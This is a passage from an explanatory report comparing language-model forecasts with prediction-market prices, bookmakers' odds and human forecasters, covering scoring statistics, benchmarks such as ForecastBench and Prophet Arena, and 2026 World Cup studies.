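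This is because the rare events had little error to remove. Forecasting 5% every time already scores 0.0475 on them, so perfect foresight improves the score by only 0.0475 per question, less than half of what modest skill gains on the even-chance events. If the set had contained 90 rare events and 10 even-chance ones, the perfect predictor of rare events would have won easily.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) makes two comparisons. The first is with a forecast that gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved yes. If 10% did, that forecast scores 0.09 without any knowledge of individual questions, so a model that scores 0.09 has done no better than this baseline. The second is a paired comparison, which averages the difference between two forecasters' errors over the questions both answered. The same method can compare a model with a market.

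A model that beats the market in a fair comparison on one set of questions may not beat it on another. Many of Polymarket's questions are about cryptocurrency and sport, so a model could beat its prices on average and still be no use on elections. Separate results for each subject would show this, if each subject has enough questions.

### How many questions it takes

Usually there aren't. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out how much the paired difference varies by chance. If the true probability of an event is q, the price is b and the model's forecast is p, then

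standard deviation of the difference = 2 × |p − b| × √(q × (1 − q))

For an event with an even chance, the standard deviation per question equals the size of the disagreement, so it is 0.10 for a model that differs from the market by ten percentage points.

Suppose the model's true lead over the market is 0.005. With ten-point disagreements, that is its lead if the truth typically lies three quarters of the way from the price to the model's forecast. (If the truth lies exactly halfway, the two are equally accurate.) After n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.10 / √n, which shrinks to 0.005 at about 1,540 questions. Even then the study would miss the lead half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting it, which researchers call 80% power, the study needs

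n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 / 0.005)² ≈ 3,140 questions

A larger lead is much easier to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 350 forecasts are enough to detect a lead of 0.02, assuming 15-point disagreements and a more lenient test that checks only for a lead, not a deficit.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions are often related. Fifty questions about one country's politics may all depend on who wins its election. If questions come in groups of ten, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, each question counts as 1/3.7 of an independent one, and the number of questions needed rises from 3,140 to about 11,600. The remedy is to treat each group as a unit when calculating the margin of error, and to repeat the test over separate periods.

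Scoring models on related questions also rewards overconfidence. In an example from Paleka, Goel and colleagues, a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips will favour heads or tails by two to one. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every flip, while one rival always says two thirds and another always says one third. Over enough flips, one of the rivals will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Similarly, the top model on a leaderboard of dozens may lead because it was right about one election that affected many questions, rather than because it is good at forecasting.

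### Wrong and ambiguous results

Some recorded outcomes are wrong. Polymarket has settled markets incorrectly or controversially, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for an AI search tool that settled questions generated from news articles. Small error rates matter most when an event is almost certain to happen or not to happen. If 2% of yes outcomes and 2% of no outcomes are recorded incorrectly, an event with a 1% chance is recorded as a yes about 3% of the time, so a forecaster who correctly says 1% will on average score worse than one who says 3%.

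Wrongly recorded outcomes distort log loss more than the Brier score, because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula in the *Pitfalls* paper implies that forecasters would improve their expected log loss by never going below about 4% or above 96%. Researchers can reduce the distortion by also reporting the Brier score, and by checking outcomes by hand and excluding ambiguous ones under a rule set before they see the scores.

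If a question's wording is ambiguous, the model and the market may also be forecasting different things. Traders bet on how the exchange will settle a contract under its rules, so the prompt should include the full settlement rules.

### Consistency checks

All of these comparisons need outcomes, which a question about 2028 won't have for years. But if a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and everyone else a combined 70%, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, whoever wins. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested for such contradictions by asking models separately about related events and calculating the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

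By that standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues then tested about a dozen combinations of models and prompts to see whether the more consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted the Brier score perfectly.

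| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A different measure of inconsistency raised the combined figures to 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations are impressive for a test that needs no outcomes, but the sample was only a dozen forecasters from 2024, and the 0.92 was the best result from ten checks. Models that are good at one task also tend to be good at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the checks partly measure general ability.

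Consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the first two checks in the table. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate.

The chance of A plus the chance of "B but not A" should equal the chance of "A or B". Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that when GPT-4 and three other models of its time estimated all three, the two parts added up to more than the whole. This is what happens if every estimate is pulled towards 50%. Suppose the right answers are 10%, 10% and 20%, and each moves a tenth of the way to 50%. The parts become 14% each, or 28% together, while the whole becomes only 23%. People make the same error, and the larger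 models showed less of it.

Incoherent probabilities can make a bet appear to have an edge when it has none. If a model is asked separately about a home win, a draw and an away win, and its probabilities add up to 110%, at least one of them is too high, and a bet on that result will look better than it is.

### Foresight Arena

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, Foresight Arena, combines several of the remedies. Each round has about seven yes/no markets from Polymarket. Before a deadline, each competing program submits a code computed from its probabilities and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the probabilities, but changing any of them would change the code. After the deadline, the program publishes its probabilities and the secret number, and the system checks that they match the code. Competitors therefore can't copy each other or revise a forecast later, and outsiders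 can check the whole record because it is stored on a public blockchain.

The system also saves Polymarket's midpoint price at the deadline. A program's Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the program's, averaged over the markets in the round. If the price is 60%, the program forecasts 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the program's is 0.04, so the program scores +0.12 on that market. A program that copies the saved price scores zero.

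The design has two weaknesses. The standard program can look up the market and its price history, so its Alpha Score measures how much the model improves on the price, not how well it forecasts without seeing the price. Anyone can enter, so a developer could run twenty programs and advertise only the one that got luckiest.

The scores in the paper's leaderboard come from a simulation, and the well-known model names are placeholders, so the leaderboard is not evidence about any real model. The simulation does show that this kind of test is slow, because three of the simulated forecasters based their answers on the true probabilities and none had a statistically significant lead over the market after about 350 forecasts each.

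## Model forecasts against market prices on politics, economics and other events

Most language models forecast politics, economics and similar events less accurately than market prices do. The best systems are nearly as accurate as the market, and a few have been slightly more accurate, usually after seeing the price. Even a less accurate system can be useful, because its mistakes differ from the market's, and an average of the two forecasts may be more accurate than either.

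Three research groups have published Brier scores for models and prices on the same questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi events. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's own system, the AIA Forecaster. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. The scores again count only the yes side.

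| Test | Questions | Model | Saw the price? | Model's score | Market's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 152 events up to September 2025, a quarter of them sport | GPT-5 | Yes | 0.128 | 0.149 |
| Alur and colleagues, backtest | 1,610 questions from busy markets, April–May 2025 | AIA Forecaster | Apparently not | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Alur and colleagues, live | 64 markets, August 2025 | AIA Forecaster | No | 0.100 | 0.111 |
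| Kim and colleagues | 856 earnings-call contracts, April–December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | No | 0.199 | 0.140 |
| Kim and colleagues | The same contracts | GPT-5.1 | Yes | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Each row uses different questions, so scores can be compared only within a row. The two rows in which a model beat the market have the fewest questions, although three recent model set-ups also scored slightly better than the market price in a much larger set of 94,453 forecasts. All the models in the table date from 2025. ForecastBench and Metaculus have tested more recent systems, but mainly against people.

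### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena takes 20 new events from Kalshi each day. An event such as the next NBA championship contains a yes/no market for each team, and the benchmark averages the scores within each event so that events with dozens of markets don't dominate the results. A search tool built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, collects news. Every model receives the same articles and the latest Kalshi prices, so the benchmark compares how well models use the information they are given. The models answer before the event, so the outcome can't appear in their training data or the articles.

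Yang and colleagues tested 23 models and settings on 1,367 events that had resolved by 11 October 2025. Only GPT-5 ranked above the market, scoring 0.184 to the market's 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006 (lower scores are better). Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.194, Llama 4 Scout 0.219 and DeepSeek-R1 0.303.

About three quarters of those events were sport. To see whether that mattered, Yang and colleagues drew smaller samples with less sport from the forecasts made up to 10 September. GPT-5's lead over the market was 0.009 on all 816 events, 0.018 when half the events were sport, and 0.021 when a quarter were. A lead of 0.021 is large by the standards of this field. But it rests on 152 events, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. (A paired comparison would probably give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report one.)

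Kalshi's prices may also have been fairly easy to beat. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 markets, or about 53 each, and many of them probably traded rarely. GPT-5 was given the price and could have gained much of its lead by correcting stale or biased quotes. That would fit the calibration figures, in which Kalshi's prices differed from the frequency with which events happened by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for GPT-5's forecasts.

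The timing of the forecasts also helped the models. Several beat the market price when the event was far off, then fell behind as it approached, because traders reacted faster to late news. Yang and colleagues excluded all forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved, which makes sense in a test of reasoning but leaves out the period when the market is strongest.

Most of the models' accuracy seems to have come from the price. In an experiment on 100 events, Yang and colleagues gave models the news, the prices, both or neither. Models given only the prices did almost as well as those given both, though adding news made their results less variable. Even with the price, most models made less extreme forecasts than the market. When an event that the market had priced as nearly certain did happen, they had usually given it a lower probability.

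How the models were asked also affected their scores. GPT-5 scored 0.239 when asked for a plain yes or no ten times, with the yeses counted, against 0.165 when asked for a probability. Asking separately for the chance of yes and the chance of no, then averaging the two implied chances of yes, improved the scores of four models out of five, by up to 0.008.

Yang and colleagues also simulated betting $1 on every market, choosing whichever side was better value by the model's probabilities. GPT-5 got back 94 cents per dollar, even though its forecasts scored better than the market's on the same events. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, getting back 98 cents, give or take 9, and none of the 23 models broke even. These returns are a rough guide at best, because the simulation included bets where the model and the price barely differed, and a few winning longshots account for much of the result.

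### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Most of these have no market price to compare forecasts with. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only Polymarket is a real-money exchange. Manifold runs mainly on play money, and on the other two sites people submit forecasts instead of trading, so a "market price" on ForecastBench is often a crowd estimate without real money behind it.

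For each market question, the benchmark supplies the price from ten days before forecasts are due. The human forecasters also had this price and used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test of whether it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, too high to reject equal accuracy. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

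In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions, where looking up a lot of data helps. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions as well. This was more impressive, because market questions more often need judgement about one-off events.

The human data are the weak point of the comparison. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and have not answered any since. Today's systems forecast different, later questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to put all the scores on one scale. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

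In November 2025, Alur and colleagues claimed that the AIA Forecaster matched the superforecasters, with a score of 0.108 against their 0.111. The comparison used the same questions that the superforecasters had answered, but it was a backtest run by the system's own developers.

### The price that hardly anyone beat

A month after the institute's announcement, Dominus (2026) examined in *The Copier Line* whether the models or the superforecasters had beaten the market price. Of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

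The correction matters because some forecasters will appear to beat the price by luck. According to Dominus, 437 of the 527 were clearly behind the price, which leaves 90 that might have been equal to it. If all 90 were exactly equal, about two would pass an ordinary 95% test for beating it. The two that did pass were Cassi's system, which led the price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' median forecast, which led by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035).

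Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out because it ranked so high on market questions. Many of the same results went into the new test, so any luck that helped put the system at the top in July would also have helped it in August.

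ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due from each forecaster's own score. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one scored 0.077 and the older one 0.084. A forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would therefore trail by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have been no worse than the price they were given, although Dominus describes them as worse. By the same reasoning, Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably beat the older price by more than the figures above.

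ForecastBench publishes its results as an index, in which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

Here d is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, and C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026. Dominus used this formula to calculate what someone who only copied prices would score.

| On market questions, August 2026 | Index |
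|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Always answering 50% would score 50, so the basic models were almost useless without the market price. Even with the price, they scored lower than they would have by repeating it. About three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price in the prompt would have, though this is a simple count without a significance test.

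Index figures from different months are not comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their lead over the market hadn't changed. The index fell because C rose as harder questions resolved.

The two claims are compatible because the Forecasting Research Institute compares models with people, while Dominus compares both with the market price. If even superforecasters beat the price only narrowly, a model can match them without clearly beating the price. The institute's overall ranking also gives half its weight to dataset questions, which have no market price. Dominus accepts the parity claim and objects only to how other people use it.

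The best systems may still be able to beat these prices. About half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. A test restricted to uncertain questions might find a lead that is hard to detect in the full set, but it would need enough of those questions.

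### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems and paid human forecasters answer the same questions. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. The AI systems can't see the humans' forecasts.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots took part. Metaculus picked the ten that did best on the questions reserved for bots, combined their forecasts (mostly by taking the median), and compared the result with the combined forecast of ten professionals on 99 other questions. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy.

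These scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome. A score of −1.25 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals, such as 49.4% instead of 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team had scored −20, equivalent to about 41% instead of 50%.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap of −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935. The improvement since spring is far too small to be significant. The improvement since 2025 is larger, as the professionals clearly won three of the first four tournaments, starting with the one in the third quarter of 2024.

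Individual bots still lag behind individual professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Averaging helps a team only if its members are good. The summer team of ten bots nearly equalled the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Most people who ask a chatbot for a forecast use something much simpler than the winning bots. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give a standard model some news and one fixed prompt. One of these came first in early 2025, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. The spring 2026 winner ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs.

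The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

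FutureEval and the Cup compare models with human forecasters rather than market prices. A bot as good as Metaculus's professionals might beat a thinly traded market but lose to a heavily traded one. The only evidence linking the two comparisons is that superforecasters narrowly beat the market price on ForecastBench, a result based on 57 resolved questions.

### What search adds

All the systems that do well in these contests use recent news. Models that rely only on what they learned in training do far worse.

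*Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On those that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall share of yes results would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5 7B, an older and much smaller model, did worse, at 0.234. The study doesn't compare the models' forecasts with Polymarket's prices, so it can't show how far behind the market they were.

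Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. This is surprising because the training data for two of the newer models could have included some of the results. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* labels the later questions "post-cutoff", but it lists a training cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, still had the best score. Without search, general improvements in a model seem to do little for its forecasts.

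Models looked much worse on an earlier benchmark, KalshiBench. Nel asked five of them about 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, again without search or prices. Only Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.227, beat a constant forecast of 40%, which would have scored 0.24. GPT-5.2 scored 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%.

That last score probably results from a misunderstanding. GPT-5.2 was prompted for a yes or no, and then for its confidence that the answer was yes. It gave a number above 50 on all but one question. If these numbers were its chances of yes, it was predicting yes almost every time and would have been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the questions resolved yes. But Nel reports that 65% of its answers were right. It must often have answered no and then given its confidence in that no, which the scoring treated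 as confidence in yes.

The published figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 show a milder form of the same mismatch. Their stated probabilities imply that they were right on roughly half of the questions, while their yes/no answers were right on about two thirds. Only Claude's stated probabilities roughly match its answers. KalshiBench is therefore weak evidence that models are severely overconfident, but it is a good reason to check what a chatbot means by "90% confident".

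In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on open markets with and without search, and withheld market prices from both versions. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The market scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system with search was better. These markets closed within days, so recent news probably decided many of them. Without search, the system did worse than it would have by forecasting 50% every time.

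Search helped less on older questions from ForecastBench. For the 76 that came from prediction platforms, it improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the system couldn't see the price. The price itself scored 0.096. This is one of the few cases in which a system beat the price without seeing it, but the backtest was small and used ForecastBench's mix of real-money and play-money prices.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the model forecast better when it chose its own searches and followed up on what it found than with three searches fixed in advance. With the weaker of two search services, the fixed searches were barely better than no search. Earlier studies that found no benefit from searching may have used similar methods.

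### Averaging the model and the price

A model's forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still improve accuracy when combined with it. The usual test is to average the two and check whether the average is more accurate than the price alone.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a model gives the event an 80% chance. Their average is 70%. If the event happens, the squared errors of the price and the model are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the 70% forecast has an error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, and the 70% forecast has an error of 0.49. Either way the averaged forecast gains 0.01. With a weight w on the price, the general rule is

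error of the average = w × price's error + (1 − w) × model's error − w × (1 − w) × gap²

where the gap is the difference between the two probabilities. The last term is why averaging helps, and it grows with the disagreement. It doesn't guarantee that the average beats the price, because the model may be so inaccurate that it drags the result down. Giving the model a little weight improves on the price only if the average squared gap is larger than the amount by which the model's Brier score trails the market's.

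The AIA Forecaster very likely adds information to the market price. Alur and colleagues had it forecast 322 markets on politics, economics and technology at five dates each, using only markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system's score was 0.015 worse than the price's, but the best mixture of the two, about two thirds price and one third system, scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone (lower is better). The 95% interval for the system's weight was 12% to 47%, which excludes zero.

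The formula implies an average squared gap of about 0.043 between the system's forecasts and market prices. This corresponds to a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points, which is large. The average squared gap was similar in the live test, at 0.052 across 1,750 open markets.

As a rule of thumb, these weights suggest that a bettor's real edge is only about a third of the gap between the system's forecast and the market price. If the price is 50% and the forecast is 70%, the best estimate is about 57%. That leaves an edge of about 7 points, and fees may take much of it.

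The result calls for some caution because Bridgewater tested its own system, using a backtest with live web search, which can return information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues checked for such leaks and estimated that they occurred in 1.65% of search results. On ForecastBench questions, replacing the forecast with 50% wherever they suspected several leaks changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The 1,610 questions also come from just 322 markets, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

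Adding the price didn't help on the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, where the system's input already included it. The system alone scored 0.075, while the mixture scored 0.079.

Kim and colleagues tried the same idea on predicting what managers will say in earnings calls, a task that should suit a language model. They used 856 contracts covering 70 calls by 50 companies, and recorded prices a week before each call. They gave GPT-5.1 different amounts of information.

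| What GPT-5.1 received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.264 |
| News | 0.237 |
| Transcript of the previous call | 0.204 |
| News and transcript | 0.199 |
| News, transcript and price | 0.167 |
| The same, with an instruction to start from the price and adjust it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price and 30% adjusted forecast | 0.139 |

The instruction to start from the price helped a great deal. Without it, the model gave the price no special weight and moved too far from it. Even with the instruction, the model's forecasts were less accurate on average than the market price. The model and the market fell on different sides of 50% on 70 contracts, and the market was closer to the truth on 42 of them. The model did better mainly when the price was between 50% and 70%.

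Kim and colleagues conclude that the final mixture outperforms the market, but the evidence is thin. The scores are 0.1392 and 0.1402, with no margin of error given. One passage also gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the lead look larger. A rough calculation from the size of the disagreements puts the standard error at about 0.001, as large as the lead. That calculation treats all 856 contracts as independent, although contracts on the same call are surely related. The formula also shows that no other fixed weight would have done noticeably better, so the adjusted forecast could add very little. One of the co-authors works for Kalshi, and the two lead authors work for LinqAlpha.

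The AIA Forecaster probably added more because it ran its own searches and produced its own estimate, while GPT-5.1 started from the price and stayed fairly close to it. A forecast close to the price is safer to use alone, but there is less to gain from averaging it with the price.

### Developers' claims of trading profits

Some developers claim far more than any of these tests show. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports what two start-up founders told him, and he believes them. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other said his firm was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

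The founders may be telling the truth. Anyone whose system has a real edge has good reason to trade on it quietly instead of entering it in a public benchmark, so published tests could well miss the best systems. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference, and turning $35 into $2 million depends on bet sizes and luck as well as forecasts. The public record of ordinary models trading real money is much worse. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), all six models that traded on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026 lost between 16% and 31% of their starting money.

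## Model forecasts against betting odds in sport

Language models that can search the web forecast football about as accurately as bookmakers' odds, and nobody has shown that they do better. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the odds themselves, which are easy to find online. In a horse racing study that hid the odds, even the strongest models of autumn 2026 were clearly less accurate than the betting public.

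Sport is a demanding test for models because the betting odds are so accurate. Form, injuries and line-ups are public, and people with a lot of money at stake study them, so by the start of a match the odds already reflect most of what a model could find. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) treats bookmakers' odds as the gold standard and sets out to predict odds, rather than results, for matches that bookmakers haven't priced.

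Sport also supplies many similar events on fixed dates, with results that are usually beyond dispute. But chance decides a lot of football matches, because there are few goals and many draws. At the 2026 World Cup, bookmakers' closing odds had a Brier score of 0.498, against 0.667 for a forecast giving each outcome a one-third chance. (Football Brier scores in this section sum the squared errors for all three outcomes.) With this much luck involved, one tournament can't reveal small differences in forecasting skill.

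### LLM-SoccerArena

The most thorough football test is LLM-SoccerArena, in which Schröder and colleagues had seven models forecast all 104 World Cup matches before they were played. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Large, some of which already have successors.

Each model forecast each match twelve times, once for every combination of web search (on or off), prompt (scoreline first or probabilities first) and timing (when that stage of the tournament opened, 24 hours before kickoff or two hours before). This gave 8,736 forecasts of the result after 90 minutes and stoppage time. Every condition covers the same matches, so differences between conditions can't be due to some having easier or harder fixtures.

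| Change in conditions | Average effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|
| Adding web search, 24 hours before kickoff | Better by 0.023 |
| Asking for probabilities before the scoreline | Worse by 0.001 |
| Forecasting 24 hours before instead of at stage opening, with search | Better by 0.005 |
| Forecasting 2 hours before instead of 24, with search | Better by 0.002 |

Web search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.004 to 0.040, so search very likely helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The improvement ranged from almost nothing for Qwen to 0.035 for GPT-5.5. Models sometimes skipped the search, so searching every time might have helped more.

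The order of the questions made no detectable difference to accuracy, though asking for probabilities first led models to predict more 1–1 draws.

The seven models' average scores 24 hours before kickoff ranged from 0.506 for Gemini to 0.546 for Mistral, and none of the 21 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Averaging all seven forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.005, because the forecasts were similar.

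Each model also rated its confidence in its forecasts. The least confident group of forecasts scored 0.620 and were right half the time, while the most confident group scored 0.423 and were right 73% of the time. These ratings are of limited use to a bettor because the confident forecasts were probably for matches with a strong favourite, on which the odds are already short.

Before the tournament, the models answered 15 longer-range questions, each with and without search and with both kinds of prompt. They picked 91% of the group winners correctly. All 28 forecasts for one group were for Portugal, but Colombia won it. Eighteen forecasts for world champion were for France and five were for Spain, which won.

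### The comparison with closing odds

For each match, Schröder and colleagues collected the odds of 15 to 25 European bookmakers immediately before kickoff. They removed each bookmaker's margin by simple division, took the median probabilities and compared them with forecasts that models with access to search had made two hours before kickoff.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 |
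| Closing odds | 0.498 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 |

Gemini did better than the odds by 0.001, but the 95% interval runs from 0.006 worse to 0.008 better, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Gemini also had the best result of seven models, and when several forecasters are similar, the best result is usually partly due to luck.

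The result doesn't show that Gemini is as good as the odds either. In the earlier worked example, a forecaster whose expected Brier score was only 0.003 better than the market's had a bet with an expected value of +15%. An interval from −0.006 to 0.008 is therefore consistent with a model that is no use to a bettor and with one that could make a lot of money.

The width of the interval implies that Gemini's lead varied by about 0.036 from match to match. A study would therefore need about 10,000 matches, or about 27 Premier League seasons, for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.001. Schröder and colleagues planned to add the Premier League, La Liga and the Bundesliga from August 2026. One full season of all three has 1,066 matches, enough to reduce the margin of error from 0.007 to about 0.002.

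The odds had an advantage because the models' forecasts were fixed two hours before kickoff. Teams normally announce their line-ups after that, and bookmakers can adjust their odds in response. Forecasts made at kickoff might have done better, but probably not by much, since moving from 24 hours to two hours before kickoff improved the scores by only 0.002. However, line-ups may matter more than the previous day's news.

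Simple division may have made the odds look slightly less accurate than they were, because it doesn't correct the favourite-longshot bias. A method that corrects it might have erased a lead as small as 0.001.

The match results are in some doubt. Schröder and colleagues report a draw rate of 27.9%, or 29 matches, while *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 draws at the same tournament under the same 90-minute rule. At least one study must have recorded some results wrongly. An error mostly changes the scores of a model and the odds in the same way, but two errors could still change Gemini's lead by about 0.001.

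Ding and colleagues found that none of their four models beat the market's Brier score at this World Cup. The odds they used scored 0.469, much better than the 0.498 that Schröder and colleagues found for odds on the same matches. The odds pointed to the right result in 71 matches in one study and 66 in the other. Different odds could explain some of these gaps, but the studies may also have recorded different results for several matches, perhaps those won in extra time. Scores from different World Cup studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same matches.

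### Whether models have their own view

A model can match the odds by working out each team's chances or by looking the odds up. The forecasts made without search show that models know a lot about football. Their average score was 0.535, more than three quarters of the way from the score for an even three-way split to the score for the closing odds. These models had no current odds to copy, though their training text surely contained rankings and older odds.

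It is much harder to tell what improves a forecast when the model can search. Schröder and colleagues classified the explanations given with 1,456 forecasts. Recent form appeared in explanations 68 percentage points more often with search than without it, odds 60 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. The models were finding both news and odds, so either could have produced the improvement from search. An explanation may also leave out what changed the forecast.

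GPT-5.5 cited the most current evidence and gained the most from search. Qwen searched often, but search led to smaller increases in its mentions of odds, injuries and sources, and its accuracy barely improved. Models that cite more current evidence may gain more from search, but two models are too few to establish that pattern, and copying the odds would explain it as well as reading the news would.

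The variation of 0.036 in Gemini's lead between matches implies that its probabilities typically differed from the odds by only about two percentage points. If they had often differed by ten points, its lead would have varied far more. By contrast, the AIA Forecaster typically differed from prediction market prices by about 21 points on politics, economics and technology. Football matches leave less room for disagreement, but two points is still very close. Someone who used Gemini to look for mispriced bets would have found few large disagreements to bet on.

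Ding and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between models' probabilities and the odds. The correlation was high even for Gemini, which mentioned the betting market in only 12% of its explanations. This doesn't prove that the models copied the odds, because any two competent forecasters will agree that Spain should beat Cape Verde. Schröder and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other almost as closely without search as with it, so their forecasts would be similar even if none of them looked at odds.

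None of these World Cup studies ran the obvious test, which is to let models search for football news while blocking every page that shows odds.

### Picks, handicaps and scorelines

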